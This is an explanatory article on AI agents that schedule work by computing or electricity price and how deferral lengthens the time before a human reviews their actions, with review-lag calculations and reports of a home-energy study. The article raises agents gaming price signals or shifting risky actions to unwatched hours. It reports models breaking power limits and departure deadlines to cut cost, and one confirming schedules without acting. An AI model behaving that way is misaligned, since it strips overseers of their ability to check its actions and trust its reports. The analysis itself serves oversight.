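# AI agents that time their own work by price, and what this does to human oversight

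## What does it mean for an AI agent to choose when it works?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, code editor or database, with little or no human input between steps. Most agents run on rented computing, which, like electricity, can cost more at some hours than at others. Since September 2026, Google has sold agent work at half price to customers who let it wait for hours when demand is low. When an agent acts can therefore depend on the price.

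Suppose an engineer tells an agent at 4 p.m. to clean up a customer database by merging duplicate records and deleting unused accounts. The agent could start at once, but it waits until 2 a.m. because computing then costs half as much. By 2:30 it has deleted forty thousand rows. If it mistook customers who buy once a year for unused accounts, the engineer won't notice until she gets in at nine, at the earliest, and the company may have saved a few dollars by waiting. This case is fictional, but agents have erased real databases. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) lists erasures by an agent from the software company Replit among the irreversible errors that make oversight a priority. The paper cites them as examples of error and does not discuss their timing.

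The half-price offer in this story is a price signal, meaning a price, discount or request to cut use that changes over time and that an agent or its scheduler can read. The part of the night when the offer holds is a cheap window. Deferral means putting off work that could be done sooner, as when the agent waits until 2 a.m. to do what it could have done at 4 p.m. Batching means collecting many pieces of work and running them together, as when an agent goes through a whole day's bug reports in one nightly run. An agent can defer a single job without batching, but batching nearly always involves some deferral, since the first item collected has to wait for the last.

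Here, "choose" means only that the output of the agent, or of the software around it, determines when the agent works. An agent can choose in this sense without having anything like a wish to save money.

### Who sets the time

In the oldest arrangement, a person chooses when the agent works. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) describes scheduled runs of the company's coding agent, and its sample instruction begins "Every night at 2am". The agent then takes the top bug from the team's list, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it enters the shared code. Runs can be hourly, nightly, weekly or one-off, and they happen on cloud servers, so the user's laptop can be closed. One sample command in Anthropic's documentation schedules the removal of a feature flag (a switch that turns part of a program on or off)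 for a week later. Price affects the timing only if the person writing the schedule considers it. That person also knows when the agent will run and could arrange for somebody to be there.

With Google's deferred tier, the provider decides when the work runs. Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (2026) reported the plan on 26 August, as one of several measures for customers alarmed by their AI bills. The tier opened in preview a week later, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). At that point it worked with one agent, Deep Research, which plans an inquiry, searches for material and analyses what it finds. The customer adds one setting to the request and gets 50% off the price of the model's work. In return, Google's scheduler queues the job and runs it in off-peak hours.

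Google Cloud's *自主式代理排程*, the Chinese edition of its guide to autonomous agent scheduling, contains the fuller terms of the preview. Google aims to finish 95% of jobs within 24 hours. A job that has not finished by then expires, and its status changes to "failed". How long a job waits in the queue depends on capacity and demand in the region, so the customer doesn't know in advance when within the 24 hours it will run. The status is "in_progress" both while the job waits and while it runs, but the list of completed steps starts to grow once work has begun. A customer who is watching that list can cancel the job, but this is not possible if it runs while they are asleep.

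These terms are mild for a research report. If the job expires, the user loses a day, and a report that arrives at 3 a.m. instead of noon harms nobody. The terms can be riskier for an agent that changes things as it works. If the 24 hours ran out halfway through a database clean-up, a job marked "failed" might have merged half the duplicates and left the rest untouched. Google Cloud suggests using the tier to scan code for security holes and fix them, which involves changing the code.

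The tier's scope grew when it left preview on 16 November 2026. Google Cloud says it now also accepts agents that customers build with Google's Agent Development Kit, and single model calls from other companies' agents, again with a 24-hour target. This wider scope matters more than the end of the preview, because Deep Research mostly reads, while an agent that a customer builds can have any tools the customer gives it, including one that deletes rows. Since November, a Google customer could therefore set up something very close to the 4 p.m. story, except that Google's scheduler, rather than the agent, would pick 2 a.m.

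Some agents also choose for themselves when to work, though mostly for reasons other than price. When a user asks Claude Code to repeat a task and gives no interval, the agent chooses a delay of between one minute and one hour after each round. According to Anthropic, it bases the delay on what it has just observed, waiting briefly while a build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending. The agent prints the delay and the reason for it. Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)*, part of the manual for an agent named Hermes, explains that with a fixed interval "you set the clock", and without one "Hermes sets the clock". Price is a factor in household energy, where *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (2026) tested language-model agents that schedule appliances around changing electricity tariffs.

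An agent that reads the price of its own computing and decides to wait would combine these pieces. An agent could also start a job in the afternoon, judge that the rest is not urgent, and send it to a deferred queue. The agent would then decide to wait, and the provider would decide how long. Who sets the time matters because it determines what the responsible person knows beforehand. Someone who schedules a job for 2 a.m. knows the hour, and the customer of a deferred queue knows a 24-hour range, but the user of a self-timing agent knows only what the agent reports, which may be nothing.

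### Who is there to look

A person can review an agent's action before it happens (approval), while it happens (live monitoring) or afterwards (later audit). The engineer in the story could have asked to see the list of rows before the agent deleted them, or watched the deletions as they ran, ready to stop them. Instead, she audits them at nine, after the agent has finished.

Researchers divide oversight into finer categories. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, separates approving a plan from confirming a single transaction, and inspecting a finished product from investigating an incident, because each gives the person different information and a different delay. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds batch review, and recommends fitting the form of oversight to how risky and how reversible an action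 is. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers and found two kinds of oversight work that come before the agent acts: configuring its limits and working out a plan with it. Both are useful but easy to confuse with approving the actions themselves. An engineer who agrees at 4 p.m. that the agent should "delete unused accounts" has approved a plan, but not the deletion of forty thousand particular rows, because nobody has the list yet.

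Some products let the owner require human approval. Google Cloud lets developers require human confirmation before an agent that operates a computer modifies data or moves money, and Microsoft offers a choice between "Autonomous" and "Review" for each scheduled task of its operations agent. Someone must still be available to answer a confirmation request, even at 2 a.m.

Staffed hours are the hours when someone who can judge and stop the agent's work is on duty. A security guard in the lobby doesn't count, and neither does an employee in another time zone who has no access to the database. Review lag is the time between an agent's action and the moment someone who can judge and stop the agent's work first looks at it. In the story the lag is six and a half hours, from 2:30 to nine. If the deletion had happened early on a Saturday and nobody came in until Monday morning, the lag would have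 been more than two days. If the engineer had been at her desk, it could have been a minute. An action that needs approval has no lag, because someone reviews it beforehand.

Deferral is easy to confuse with review lag, but they are different quantities. The ten-hour deferral from 4 p.m. to 2 a.m. did no harm, because nothing had happened to the database yet. Any harm built up in the hours after 2:30. Deferral can even shorten the lag, as when a job submitted at 11 p.m. waits until ten the next morning and runs during staffed hours. Computing and electricity prices differ in whether they usually push work toward the night or away from it.

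A long delay before a person reviews an agent's action matters more if the action can't be undone. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists modifying production databases, the live ones a business runs on, among the irreversible actions for which later review may not be enough. It argues that where irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, somebody must be able to intervene in real time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks a person only after committing to an action. Reversible work is less worrying, but an audit of it can still miss errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who review only an agent's outputs do not reliably catch its mistakes. If so, a prompt audit in the morning is less useful than the same person's attention during the run.

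### What gets cheaper, and what carries the risk

Google's discount applies to model inference, which means running the model to produce its reasoning, text and commands. Executing a command that deletes a row costs almost nothing at any hour. The danger comes from executing the command, since the reasoning before it, however long and expensive, changes nothing outside the computer that runs it. So, at least in principle, an agent could do its reasoning at night, when inference is discounted, and execute dangerous commands during staffed hours.

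On a rough calculation, the separation might cost little. Suppose the clean-up needs $10 of inference at the ordinary price and $5 in the cheap window. The agent works through the night, draws up its list of deletions and stops. The engineer approves the list at nine, and the agent uses the last tenth of its inference, now at full price, to carry out the deletions and check the result. The bill is nine tenths of $5 plus one tenth of $10, or $5.50. In general, if the discount is *d* and a share *h* of the inference has to wait for staffed hours, the saving falls from *d* to *d*(1 − *h*), here from 50% to 45%. Google's system keeps the record of a deferred call for seven days, and a later call can continue from it, so a plan made on Friday night can wait until Monday.

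Coding agents often work this way already. Claude Code's scheduled runs put their changes on separate branches, copies of the code that don't affect the main version until someone merges them. The agent can write a fix at 2 a.m. and a person can decide at 10 a.m. whether to merge it. But this depends on how the agent is set up. The same scheduled runs can write to other services through any connections the user has included, and according to Anthropic's documentation, a new task includes all of the user's connections by default. In Cloudflare's sample code for agent builders, scheduled jobs send people reminders and daily digests, and a person checking at 10 a.m. would be too late to stop a message sent at 2 a.m.

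The separation is harder when later reasoning depends on the result of an earlier action. An agent that must delete the duplicates before it can see which accounts remain stops at the first held command, and most of its inference may then fall outside the cheap window. In the formula, *h* grows and the saving shrinks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes software that traces which planned steps depend on a held action and carries on with the others. That would preserve part of the discount, more for a job with many independent branches than for one long chain of dependent steps.

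Some machines cannot do their work at one time and have it take effect at another. When an electric car charger waits for cheap power, it delays the charging itself. A trading program that waits for the right price delays the sale, and a home-energy agent has to run the dishwasher while power is cheap. Much of the evidence on timing by price comes from electricity and financial markets, so it is of limited use for understanding AI agents. It applies most directly to agents whose actions take effect immediately, like the one in the database story, and less to an agent whose overnight work ends in a draft.

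Three questions about such agents remain open. The first is whether waiting for cheap hours weakens human review because work moves to times when the people who could stop it are at home. This could happen even with an honest agent and a sensible discount. The second is whether waiting rewards gaming, so that an agent earns more by making its work look movable, or by affecting the price, than by moving useful work. The third is whether waiting shifts risky actions in particular to hours with little supervision. This is a stronger claim than a general weakening of review, since it requires the dangerous part of an agent's work to move more than the rest. That could happen if the riskiest jobs happen to be the ones that can wait, or if training has favoured the hours in which nobody objects.

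## Are the cheap hours the ones when few people are watching?

Whether the cheap hours are unwatched depends on the tariff, where the agent's owner lives and who is on duty. For an office that works Monday to Friday, weekends matter more than nights. In the database story, the agent waited until 2 a.m. because computing cost half as much then, and by that time the engineer had gone home. Cheap and unwatched hours coincide like this under some tariffs in some places, because demand and prices fall when people leave work. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell half-price computing around the clock, the Chinese company DeepSeek has a tariff under which the whole New York working day is cheap, and solar power can make electricity cheapest around lunchtime.

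### Half price at any hour

The simplest way to pay less for a model's work is a batch interface. The customer sends a file of requests, the provider processes them when it has capacity, and the customer collects the answers later at half the ordinary price. OpenAI's *Batch API* lists 24 hours as the only completion window a customer can set, and according to OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ*, the company cannot change it on request. Google's *Batch API* gives 24 hours as a target. Under Anthropic's *Batch processing*, a batch expires if it hasn't finished within 24 hours.

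In practice the wait is usually much shorter. Anthropic starts on each batch as soon as it can and finishes most of them within an hour. Google says most of its batches take far less than a day, and OpenAI says its batches often do too. A batch sent at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday will probably be done by about 3 p.m. Customers get the discount for accepting uncertainty about when the work will be done, and the discount is no larger at night. Someone who sends a batch at 10 a.m. pays the same as someone who sends it at 4:45 p.m. and is much more likely to be at work while it runs. But heavy demand can slow a batch down, and one sent on Friday afternoon may still be running on Saturday.

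Longer windows make the hour harder to predict. IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, reports that customers of Amazon's Bedrock service can set a batch's time limit from 24 to 168 hours. A customer who chose 168 hours, a full week, would not know which day the work would run.

Most of the uses these companies suggest for batches, such as sorting data or testing models, change nothing outside the provider's computers. But a batched request at Anthropic can use tools, including web search, code execution and connectors to other companies' services. If one of those connectors can write to a database, the batch can too. Anthropic runs the same cycle of reasoning and tool use as in a live request, but allows more rounds because there is no open connection to maintain. The output arrives as a file at the end, so nobody can read it as the model writes it. Customers can cancel a batch after sending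 it but can't edit it, and cancellation can take a while (up to ten minutes at OpenAI). A batch at 11 a.m. may therefore run with as little live monitoring as one at 2 a.m., although at 11 a.m. somebody will be around to deal with the result.

An agent usually needs the answer to one request before it can write the next, so batches, which can take up to 24 hours each, are too slow. Google and OpenAI sell a second half-price service, called flex, with shorter waits. Google's *Flex inference* sets a target of one to 15 minutes per request and runs the work on off-peak capacity that Google can withdraw when full-price traffic rises. Google recommends it for background agents, including those that update customer records, so the discount is also meant for agents that change data. OpenAI's *Flex processing* charges batch rates in return for slower replies and occasional refusals.

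When flex capacity runs out, the request fails, and the software around the agent has to try again or pay more. Google's sample code waits five seconds, then ten, and then pays full price. Those waits are too short to shift work into the night. But a developer set on getting the discount could let the waits keep doubling. Thirteen of them add up to more than eleven hours, enough to delay a request from 4 p.m. until after 3 a.m. Flex has no fixed cheap hours, but requests should fail most often when demand is high, so software that keeps retrying for hours will tend to get through when demand is low.

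Cloud companies rent out whole machines on similar terms. An interruptible machine, often called a spot machine, costs less because it would otherwise sit idle, but the provider may take it back at short notice. An agent that depends on one may start at any hour and lose the machine halfway through its work.

### How long an action waits for a reviewer

To compare these schedules, suppose one reviewer works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., Monday to Friday, and starts each shift by looking at everything the agent did while she was away. Her week has five gaps: four weeknights of 16 hours each and one weekend of 64 hours, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. Actions during her shift have no review lag, on the generous assumption that she notices them at once.

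An action at a random moment in a gap of *g* hours waits *g*/2 hours on average. If the agent's actions spread evenly over the 168 hours of the week, the share that falls into that gap is *g*/168. Multiplying the two and adding up the five gaps gives the average lag for the whole week:

(4 × 16² + 64²) / (2 × 168) = 5,120 / 336 ≈ 15.2 hours

The weekend accounts for so much of the waiting because the sum squares the length of each gap. A longer gap catches more actions, and each one waits longer on average. The weekend gap takes up 38% of the week but contributes 4,096 of the 5,120 in the sum, or 80% of all the waiting.

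If an agent acts once a day at 2 a.m., the lag is seven hours from Monday to Friday, 55 hours on Saturday and 31 hours on Sunday, for a seven-day average of 17.3 hours. If it acts at 1 p.m. instead, there is no lag on weekdays, but the lag is 44 hours on Saturday and 20 hours on Sunday.

| When the agent acts | Average review lag |
|---|---|
| Evenly over the whole week | 15.2 hours |
| 2 a.m. every day | 17.3 hours |
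| 2 a.m., Monday to Friday | 7 hours |
| 1 p.m. every day | 9.1 hours |
| 1 p.m., Monday to Friday | 0 hours |

An agent that works only on weekday nights therefore has its work reviewed sooner, on average, than one that works at lunchtime every day. One might expect the opposite, since few people are watching at 2 a.m.

By the same calculation, covering the four weeknights would add 64 hours of duty a week and cut the average wait for evenly spread work from 15.2 hours to 12.2. Day shifts on Saturday and Sunday would add only 16 hours of duty and cut the wait to 5.3 hours. A single check at 9 a.m. on each weekend day, with nobody staying on, would cut it to 7.2 hours.

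These figures are minimums because they are calculated as if the reviewer cleared the whole backlog instantly at nine on Monday, when 38% of the week's output from an agent working at a steady rate is waiting for her. They also count all actions equally, although a draft can wait 55 hours without harm while a deletion may need review within an hour.

### DeepSeek's clock in different cities

DeepSeek is the clearest case of AI computing priced by time of day, and it has tried two versions. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Slashes Off-Peak Prices to Balance Out AI Demand* (2025) reported one of them, which cut prices by half on one model and three quarters on another from 12:30 a.m. to 8:30 a.m. Beijing time. In winter, those hours were 11:30 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. in New York.

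The present tariff was first reported as a surcharge, when The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China's AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) described a plan to double prices in busy hours from mid-July. The article called this the first time DeepSeek had varied its prices by time of day, which overlooks the discount of 2025. The tariff took effect at midnight Beijing time on 17 August, and DeepSeek (2026) presented the lower rate as a way to allow "more flexible workload scheduling". According to Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, a million output tokens (short pieces of text, the unit in which providers bill) from the V4-Flash model had cost $0.28. The new price was $1.32 in peak hours and $0.66 at other times. Even the lower rate was more than twice the old price, but only the difference between the two rates matters to an agent deciding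 when to work.

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists the peak hours as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday, which is 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. The other 133 of the week's 168 hours are half price. Weekends also had peak hours during the first week, but DeepSeek removed them from 23 August. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that DeepSeek did this to give customers more freedom to plan weekend work and to balance the load better across its computers. Franzen (2026) reported in VentureBeat that V4.1-Flash, a newer model released in September, also had peak rates double its off-peak rates.

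In Beijing, this tariff fits the assumption that the cheap hours are the ones when few people are watching. The only half-price hours in a nine-to-five day are the two-hour lunch break from noon. A job that reaches the agent in the morning can wait until then, when the reviewer is still nominally on duty. A job that arrives after 2 p.m. has to wait until 6 p.m., an hour after she has left, and she will see the result 15 hours later, or 63 hours later if it is a Friday. If jobs arrive evenly through her working day and the agent always holds them for the next half-price hour, the average lag between a job running and her seeing the result is 9.2 hours, compared with zero if the agent ran each job on arrival.

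The saving on each job can be tiny. Suppose an agent using the larger V4-Pro model rereads 20 million tokens of stored context, reads a million new ones and writes half a million. At DeepSeek's early September prices, that costs $4.18 at peak hours and $2.09 off-peak. An owner in Beijing who lets this job wait on a Friday afternoon saves about two dollars and adds 63 hours to the time before anyone looks. The reason to wait is stronger for a company that runs ten thousand such jobs a month, which would save about $21,000.

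The same tariff has quite different effects elsewhere. The table gives local times in winter and assumes that the reviewer in each city works from nine to five. The last column covers jobs that arrive during the reviewer's shift and start as soon as the price is low.

| City | Peak hours, local time | Half-price hours in a 9-to-5 day | Average lag if the agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 9 a.m.–noon, 2–6 p.m. | 2 of 8 | 9.2 hours |
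| Bengaluru | 6:30–9:30 a.m., 11:30 a.m.–3:30 p.m. | 3.5 of 8 | 0 |
| Paris | 2–5 a.m., 7–11 a.m. | 6 of 8 | 0 |
| New York | 8–11 p.m., 1–5 a.m. | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| San Francisco | 5–8 p.m., 10 p.m.–2 a.m. | 8 of 8 | 0 |

In New York, an agent has no reason to put off daytime work, and 2 a.m. on a weekday is one of the expensive hours. If the engineer in the story worked there and her agent ran on DeepSeek, waiting from 4 p.m. to 2 a.m. would have doubled the bill. In San Francisco, the winter price doubles at 5 p.m. from Monday to Thursday, just as the reviewer leaves, so the tariff gives the agent a mild incentive to finish while she is still there. In Paris and Bengaluru, an agent that waits will wait a few hours at most and still start during the shift.

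Journal du Net's *Le prix de votre IA dépend maintenant de l'heure qu'il est* (2026) observed in September that DeepSeek's peak hours matched Chinese office hours and split the French working day in two. The peak ended at noon in Paris then, but it has ended at 11 a.m. since the clocks went back in October, because DeepSeek's hours don't shift with French time. Anyone who wrote a schedule in local time last summer may now be off by an hour.

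These differences arise because DeepSeek charges more when its customers are busy, and the peak hours suggest that most of them keep Chinese office hours. Work gets cheaper as the office empties for an owner who keeps the same hours as most of a provider's customers, but for an owner on the other side of the world it is cheaper during office hours. This should hold for any provider whose price follows demand.

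Weekends are an exception, because they are cheap almost everywhere at once. The longest run of half-price time lasts 63 hours. In Beijing it goes from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday, filling all but the first hour of the longest gap between reviews. In New York it goes from 5 a.m. on Friday to 8 p.m. on Sunday. If an agent spread its work evenly over all of DeepSeek's half-price hours, the average lag would be 18.3 hours in Beijing and 17.0 in New York, compared with 15.2 for an agent that ignored the price. The cities differ less on this measure than in the table because the weekend dominates both averages. But the New York owner can avoid the lag without paying more by keeping the agent to weekday office hours, since all 40 are half price there, compared with only ten in Beijing.

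DeepSeek's change on 23 August made the weekend effect somewhat stronger. Under the first week's rules, which had peak hours on all seven days, the Beijing average would have been 16.8 hours.

Public holidays make the gap longer. 金融界's *DeepSeek发布API峰谷时间说明，调休上班周末及中国法定节假日全天均按空闲时段计费* (2026), an article labelled AI-generated by the Chinese finance site, reported that DeepSeek also charges the lower rate all day on China's public holidays. This year's National Day holiday ran from Thursday 1 October to Wednesday 7 October. If a job had waited until 6 p.m. on the evening before the holiday, it would have run while the office was empty, and a reviewer who returned at 9 a.m. on Thursday 8 October would have seen it 183 hours later. China makes up for some of these days off by making certain weekend days working days, and DeepSeek charges the lower rate all day on those too. On Saturday 10 October,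 a Beijing office could have had its staff at work and its agents at half price all day, whereas on other working days the two overlap only at lunchtime.

### Prices that software can read

Owners don't need to study these timetables, because some tools let an agent look up the price itself. Bitrix24, a maker of business software, has an address on its platform that returns the cost of AI work for every hour of the week. Bitrix24's *Off-peak schedule* describes the intended use: "an agent reads the schedule and moves deferrable bulk tasks into the cheap windows". The reply includes the current hour's multiplier, the number of hours until the next cheaper hour, and a grid of all 168 hourly multipliers. A multiplier of 0.5 means that a request uses up the company's monthly allowance at half the normal rate. Work in cheap hours also counts for less against the daily and weekly limits, so an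 agent that has nearly reached a limit has a second reason to wait.

Bitrix24 publishes a sample reply that lists 28 half-price hours in one week. The numbers may be invented, but they are still a good test of the assumption that the cheap hours are the ones when few people are watching. Eleven of the hours are on Monday and only one is on Sunday, so the weekend is not especially cheap in this sample. None of the 28 falls within a weekday shift in London, but 15 fall within one in Beijing.

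The sample time is 11 a.m. UTC on a Thursday. The next cheaper hour starts at 3 p.m., with a 13% discount, and the first half-price hour is at 2 a.m. on Saturday. If the reviewer works in London, an agent that takes the first saving acts while she is at work, but one that waits for the lowest price acts 55 hours before she returns, even though both read the schedule correctly.

Bitrix24 also recalculates the grid from actual load and advises agents to reread it before planning anything. A manager who arranged cover for last month's cheap hours could find that the agents now work at other times.

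Fixed timetables are easier to plan around, but software can get them wrong in small ways. LiteLLM, a program that tracks what a company spends on models, lets users enter a provider's cheap hours by weekday. LiteLLM's *Off-Peak Pricing* notes that 11 p.m. on Friday in UTC is already Saturday in Shanghai, and the program lets users choose which time zone determines when the weekend begins. It prices each request by the time it finishes, so a long request that starts shortly before a cheap window and ends inside it counts as cheap. LiteLLM only tracks spending and doesn't delay any work. A scheduler that used the same timetable would need to handle these details as carefully, or it would run Friday's work at the wrong price and perhaps during the wrong shift.

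Some people assume that night is cheap without checking the price. On ClawHub, a site for sharing add-ons for the agent OpenClaw, one add-on runs a queue of agent tasks at 2 a.m. and leaves a log for the morning. ClawHub's *Compute during Off-Peak Hours for Complex Jobs* warns that each task starts a new agent session with the owner's full privileges and access to the credentials on the machine, without a sandbox (a sealed-off environment that would limit any damage). The instructions tell owners to inspect each task and test it by hand first, which amounts to approving the plan in advance and leaves the log as the only review afterward.

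The script never looks up a price. Its description cites spot pricing and idle machines at night, but an owner who pays a flat rate per token saves nothing by waiting until 2 a.m., and an owner in New York who uses DeepSeek pays double on five nights out of seven. These owners would face the longer lag without getting a discount.

The weekend problem comes from one line of the script, `0 2 * * *`, which schedules the runs for 2 a.m. every day. With the nine-to-five reviewer, the average lag is 17.3 hours. Changing the last asterisk to `1-5` would limit the runs to Monday to Friday and cut the average to seven hours. The script also keeps each task in the queue until the owner deletes it by hand, so a task added on Friday afternoon runs on Saturday, Sunday and Monday before anybody has read the first log. Repeating a research summary, the add-on's own example, wastes some computing, but a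 task that billed customers would bill them three times.

### Electricity at midday

Agents that control electrical equipment face a different daily pattern of prices. On a grid with many solar panels, the wholesale price of electricity tends to dip around midday, when the panels produce most. If supply far exceeds demand, the price can fall below zero, so that producers pay others to take their power. Some household tariffs pass these changes on to customers, with a new price every half hour. For a home-energy agent on such a tariff, the cheapest time may be 1 p.m. rather than 2 a.m., though power may still be cheaper at night in winter or when the night is windy.

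Midday is a good time for an agent to act if its reviewer works nine to five. The 1 p.m. agent in the first table has an average lag of 9.1 hours, all of it from Saturday and Sunday. But very low midday prices are also most likely on those days, because many factories and offices are closed while solar panels produce as much as on any other day. An agent that acted only at the lowest prices would do more of its work at weekends than one that ran at 1 p.m. daily, so its average lag would be longer.

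Cheap electricity at midday does not make AI models cheap at midday. DeepSeek charges more during its peak hours, which cover most of the sunny part of the Beijing day, because, as The Next Web explained, the company runs short of chips when too many customers use it at once. A home-energy agent that ran on DeepSeek could pay peak prices at 11 a.m. to schedule the dishwasher for noon, when electricity is cheap. The midday drop in electricity prices matters to agents that run appliances and to companies that run their own computers on a variable electricity tariff, but customers who pay by the token don't get the lower price.

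A household is also supervised at different hours from an office. The person who can judge whether the agent should be charging the car or running the heating is usually the one who lives there, and on weekdays she may be out from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. An action at 1 p.m. on one of those days goes unreviewed for five hours, while on a Saturday she may be home when it happens. If she is home every weekend, the average delay for an action taken at 1 p.m. every day is 3.6 hours.

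## How does an agent decide to wait, and what does that decision leave out?

In the simplest case, an agent deciding when to run a job knows how long the job takes, its deadline and what each hour costs, and it picks the cheapest start time that meets the deadline. Language models can do this almost perfectly if they have a tool for the arithmetic. But developers usually set these agents up to minimise the bill, which is the same whether someone looks at the work after five minutes or 55 hours.

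### Finding the cheapest start

Suppose an electric car needs three hours of charging between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and the charger can't pause once it has started. The prices for the eight hours are 22, 20, 5, 30, 28, 12, 11 and 12 pence per kilowatt-hour. The car can start at any of six times.

| Start | Prices of the three hours | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 p.m. | 22 + 20 + 5 | 47 |
| 11 p.m. | 20 + 5 + 30 | 55 |
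| Midnight | 5 + 30 + 28 | 63 |
| 1 a.m. | 30 + 28 + 12 | 70 |
| 2 a.m. | 28 + 12 + 11 | 51 |
| 3 a.m. | 12 + 11 + 12 | 35 |

The cheapest single hour begins at midnight. An agent that started then would pay 5p per kilowatt-hour in that hour, then 30p and 28p in the next two, which is the second-highest total in the table. The best start is 3 a.m., although no hour after 3 a.m. is as cheap as the midnight hour. With a 7-kilowatt charger, the midnight start costs £4.41 and the 3 a.m. start £2.45.

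In general, if a job lasts *d* slots and uses the same energy *E* in each, the cost of starting in slot *s* is

cost(*s*) = *E* × (*C*ₛ + *C*ₛ₊₁ + … + *C*ₛ₊d₋₁)

where *C* is the price in each slot. The agent works this out for every start that meets the deadline and takes the lowest. Moving the start one slot later drops one price from the front of the sum and adds one at the back, so it helps only if the added slot is cheaper than the dropped one. Delaying the midnight start by an hour drops 5p and adds 12p, which is why the total rises to 70.

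Picking the cheapest slot works for a job that fits into one slot, and a similar rule works for jobs that can pause. A charger that could stop and restart would take the three cheapest hours of the night, wherever they fell, for a total of 28. Picking the cheapest slot fails for long, unbroken jobs because the hours next to it may be expensive.

A small change in the deadline can move the cheapest start time by hours. If the driver has to leave at 5 a.m. instead of 6 a.m., the 3 a.m. start is no longer possible, and the cheapest remaining one is 10 p.m., which is five hours earlier and adds 84p to the bill.

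Waiting can have a cost even when the job meets its deadline. If each hour of delay costs *w*, the agent should add *w* times the hours waited to each total. Waiting from 10 p.m. to 3 a.m. saves 84p over five hours, so it is worthwhile only if *w* is below about 17p. For a car parked overnight, *w* is practically zero. It can be much higher for a coding agent whose colleague needs the result before she can carry on, because an hour of her time probably costs more than all the computing.

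AI work is harder to schedule this way than car charging. A dishwasher cycle takes the same time every night, but an agent that expects to clean up a database in three hours may need five. The agent therefore has to leave a margin before the deadline, and some of its work may run into expensive hours.

### Five language models on a British tariff

Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026) gave a version of this problem to five language models in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*. The agent received requests in ordinary English and had to schedule a washing machine for two hours, a dishwasher for an hour and a half and a car charger for six hours. It had the next day's prices in advance from Agile, a tariff from the British supplier Octopus Energy that changes every half hour. The car needed 87% of the electricity, so the total cost depended mostly on when it charged.

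The models had tools to help with the arithmetic. One fetched the 48 half-hourly prices and another listed the cheapest windows for a job of a given length. The agent then called a third tool to commit a start time, or a fourth to report that no schedule would fit. For comparison, the researchers calculated the true optimum with a conventional optimisation program, which took less than a second per day of prices. The study covered more than 1,100 runs over 12 days between April and June 2026, with prices ranging from calm to volatile.

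The agents handled ordinary requests very well. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the cheapest possible schedule in all 36 of their three-appliance runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it in 86% of its runs, and its schedules never cost more than 4.4% above the minimum. The two open models were less consistent on days when prices were volatile, and Qwen-3's worst schedule cost more than twice the minimum.

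The three commercial models also ran for seven consecutive days of past prices, planning each day the evening before. The researchers set them against some simple rules:

| How the start is chosen | Cost over seven days |
|---|---|
| Start immediately | £72.13 |
| Start in the cheapest half hour | £55.33 |
| Start at midnight | £51.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | £25.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | £24.77 |
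| GPT-4o-mini | £24.63 |
| Optimum | £24.10 |

The optimal schedule cost £27.17 less than the midnight timer, and the agents achieved between 96.7% and 98.0% of that saving. Starting in the cheapest half hour, the same mistake as in the car example but with real tariffs, cost more than the timer, which doesn't use prices. A single week can't show what a household would save in a year, but it does show that these agents can find cheap hours.

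### When the cheapest start breaks a rule

In the same study, Jonah and colleagues also wrote 13 scenarios in which the cheapest schedule was not allowed because it conflicted with something else, such as a departure time, a limit on the household's total power or an instruction that contradicted the calendar. In some scenarios no schedule was allowed, and the agent was supposed to report that. Claude complied in 92% of cases, Gemini in 86%, Qwen-3 in 72%, GPT-4o-mini in 65% and Llama-3.3 in 50%.

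GPT-4o-mini had come closest to the optimum in the seven-day trial, but its skill at finding low prices did not carry over to obeying limits. In one scenario the house could draw at most 9 kilowatts. The car charger takes 7.4, which leaves too little for either of the other appliances, so the car has to charge alone. GPT-4o-mini broke the limit every time. It also charged the car overnight whenever a user asked, even though the calendar showed a 5:30 a.m. departure. Breaking the rules made these schedules 153% cheaper on average than the best legal ones. Savings above 100% are presumably possible because some of Agile's prices fall below zero, so a household can earn money by using power. Anyone comparing agents by their bills would have ranked these schedules first.

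Claude and Gemini failed in a way that is harder to notice, because a user who read their explanations would have found nothing wrong. In a scenario with no time to spare, both correctly stated that the car had to be ready by 6:30 a.m., but scheduled a start half an hour too late. In a different set-up, the agent wrote its commands as free text for other software to interpret. In 89% of Claude's failed single-appliance runs there, it confirmed the schedule without having called any tool, so no appliance would have started.

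Stricter instructions helped some models and hurt others. When the models were told that limits came before cost, Gemini's success rate in the scenario with the contradictory instruction rose from 33% to 100%, while Llama's fell from 67% to zero. Jonah and colleagues therefore recommend an independent rule-based check on every committed schedule before any device acts on it. Such a check would have caught the late start, because it compares the start time with the deadline and does not rely on the explanation.

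In an earlier Austrian experiment, *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System*, El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl (2025) tested three open models on the same three appliances, with one day of real prices and 75 runs in all. Every model scheduled a washing machine perfectly, but with all three appliances, Llama-3.3 succeeded in five runs out of five, Qwen-3 in one and GPT-OSS in none. Jonah and colleagues later got Qwen-3 to schedule all three every time by having it call tools in a structured format, so the free-text interface probably caused much of the earlier failure. Llama's perfect record also looks less impressive because the Austrian experiment included no power limits or impossible requests, and Llama came last in the British conflict tests.

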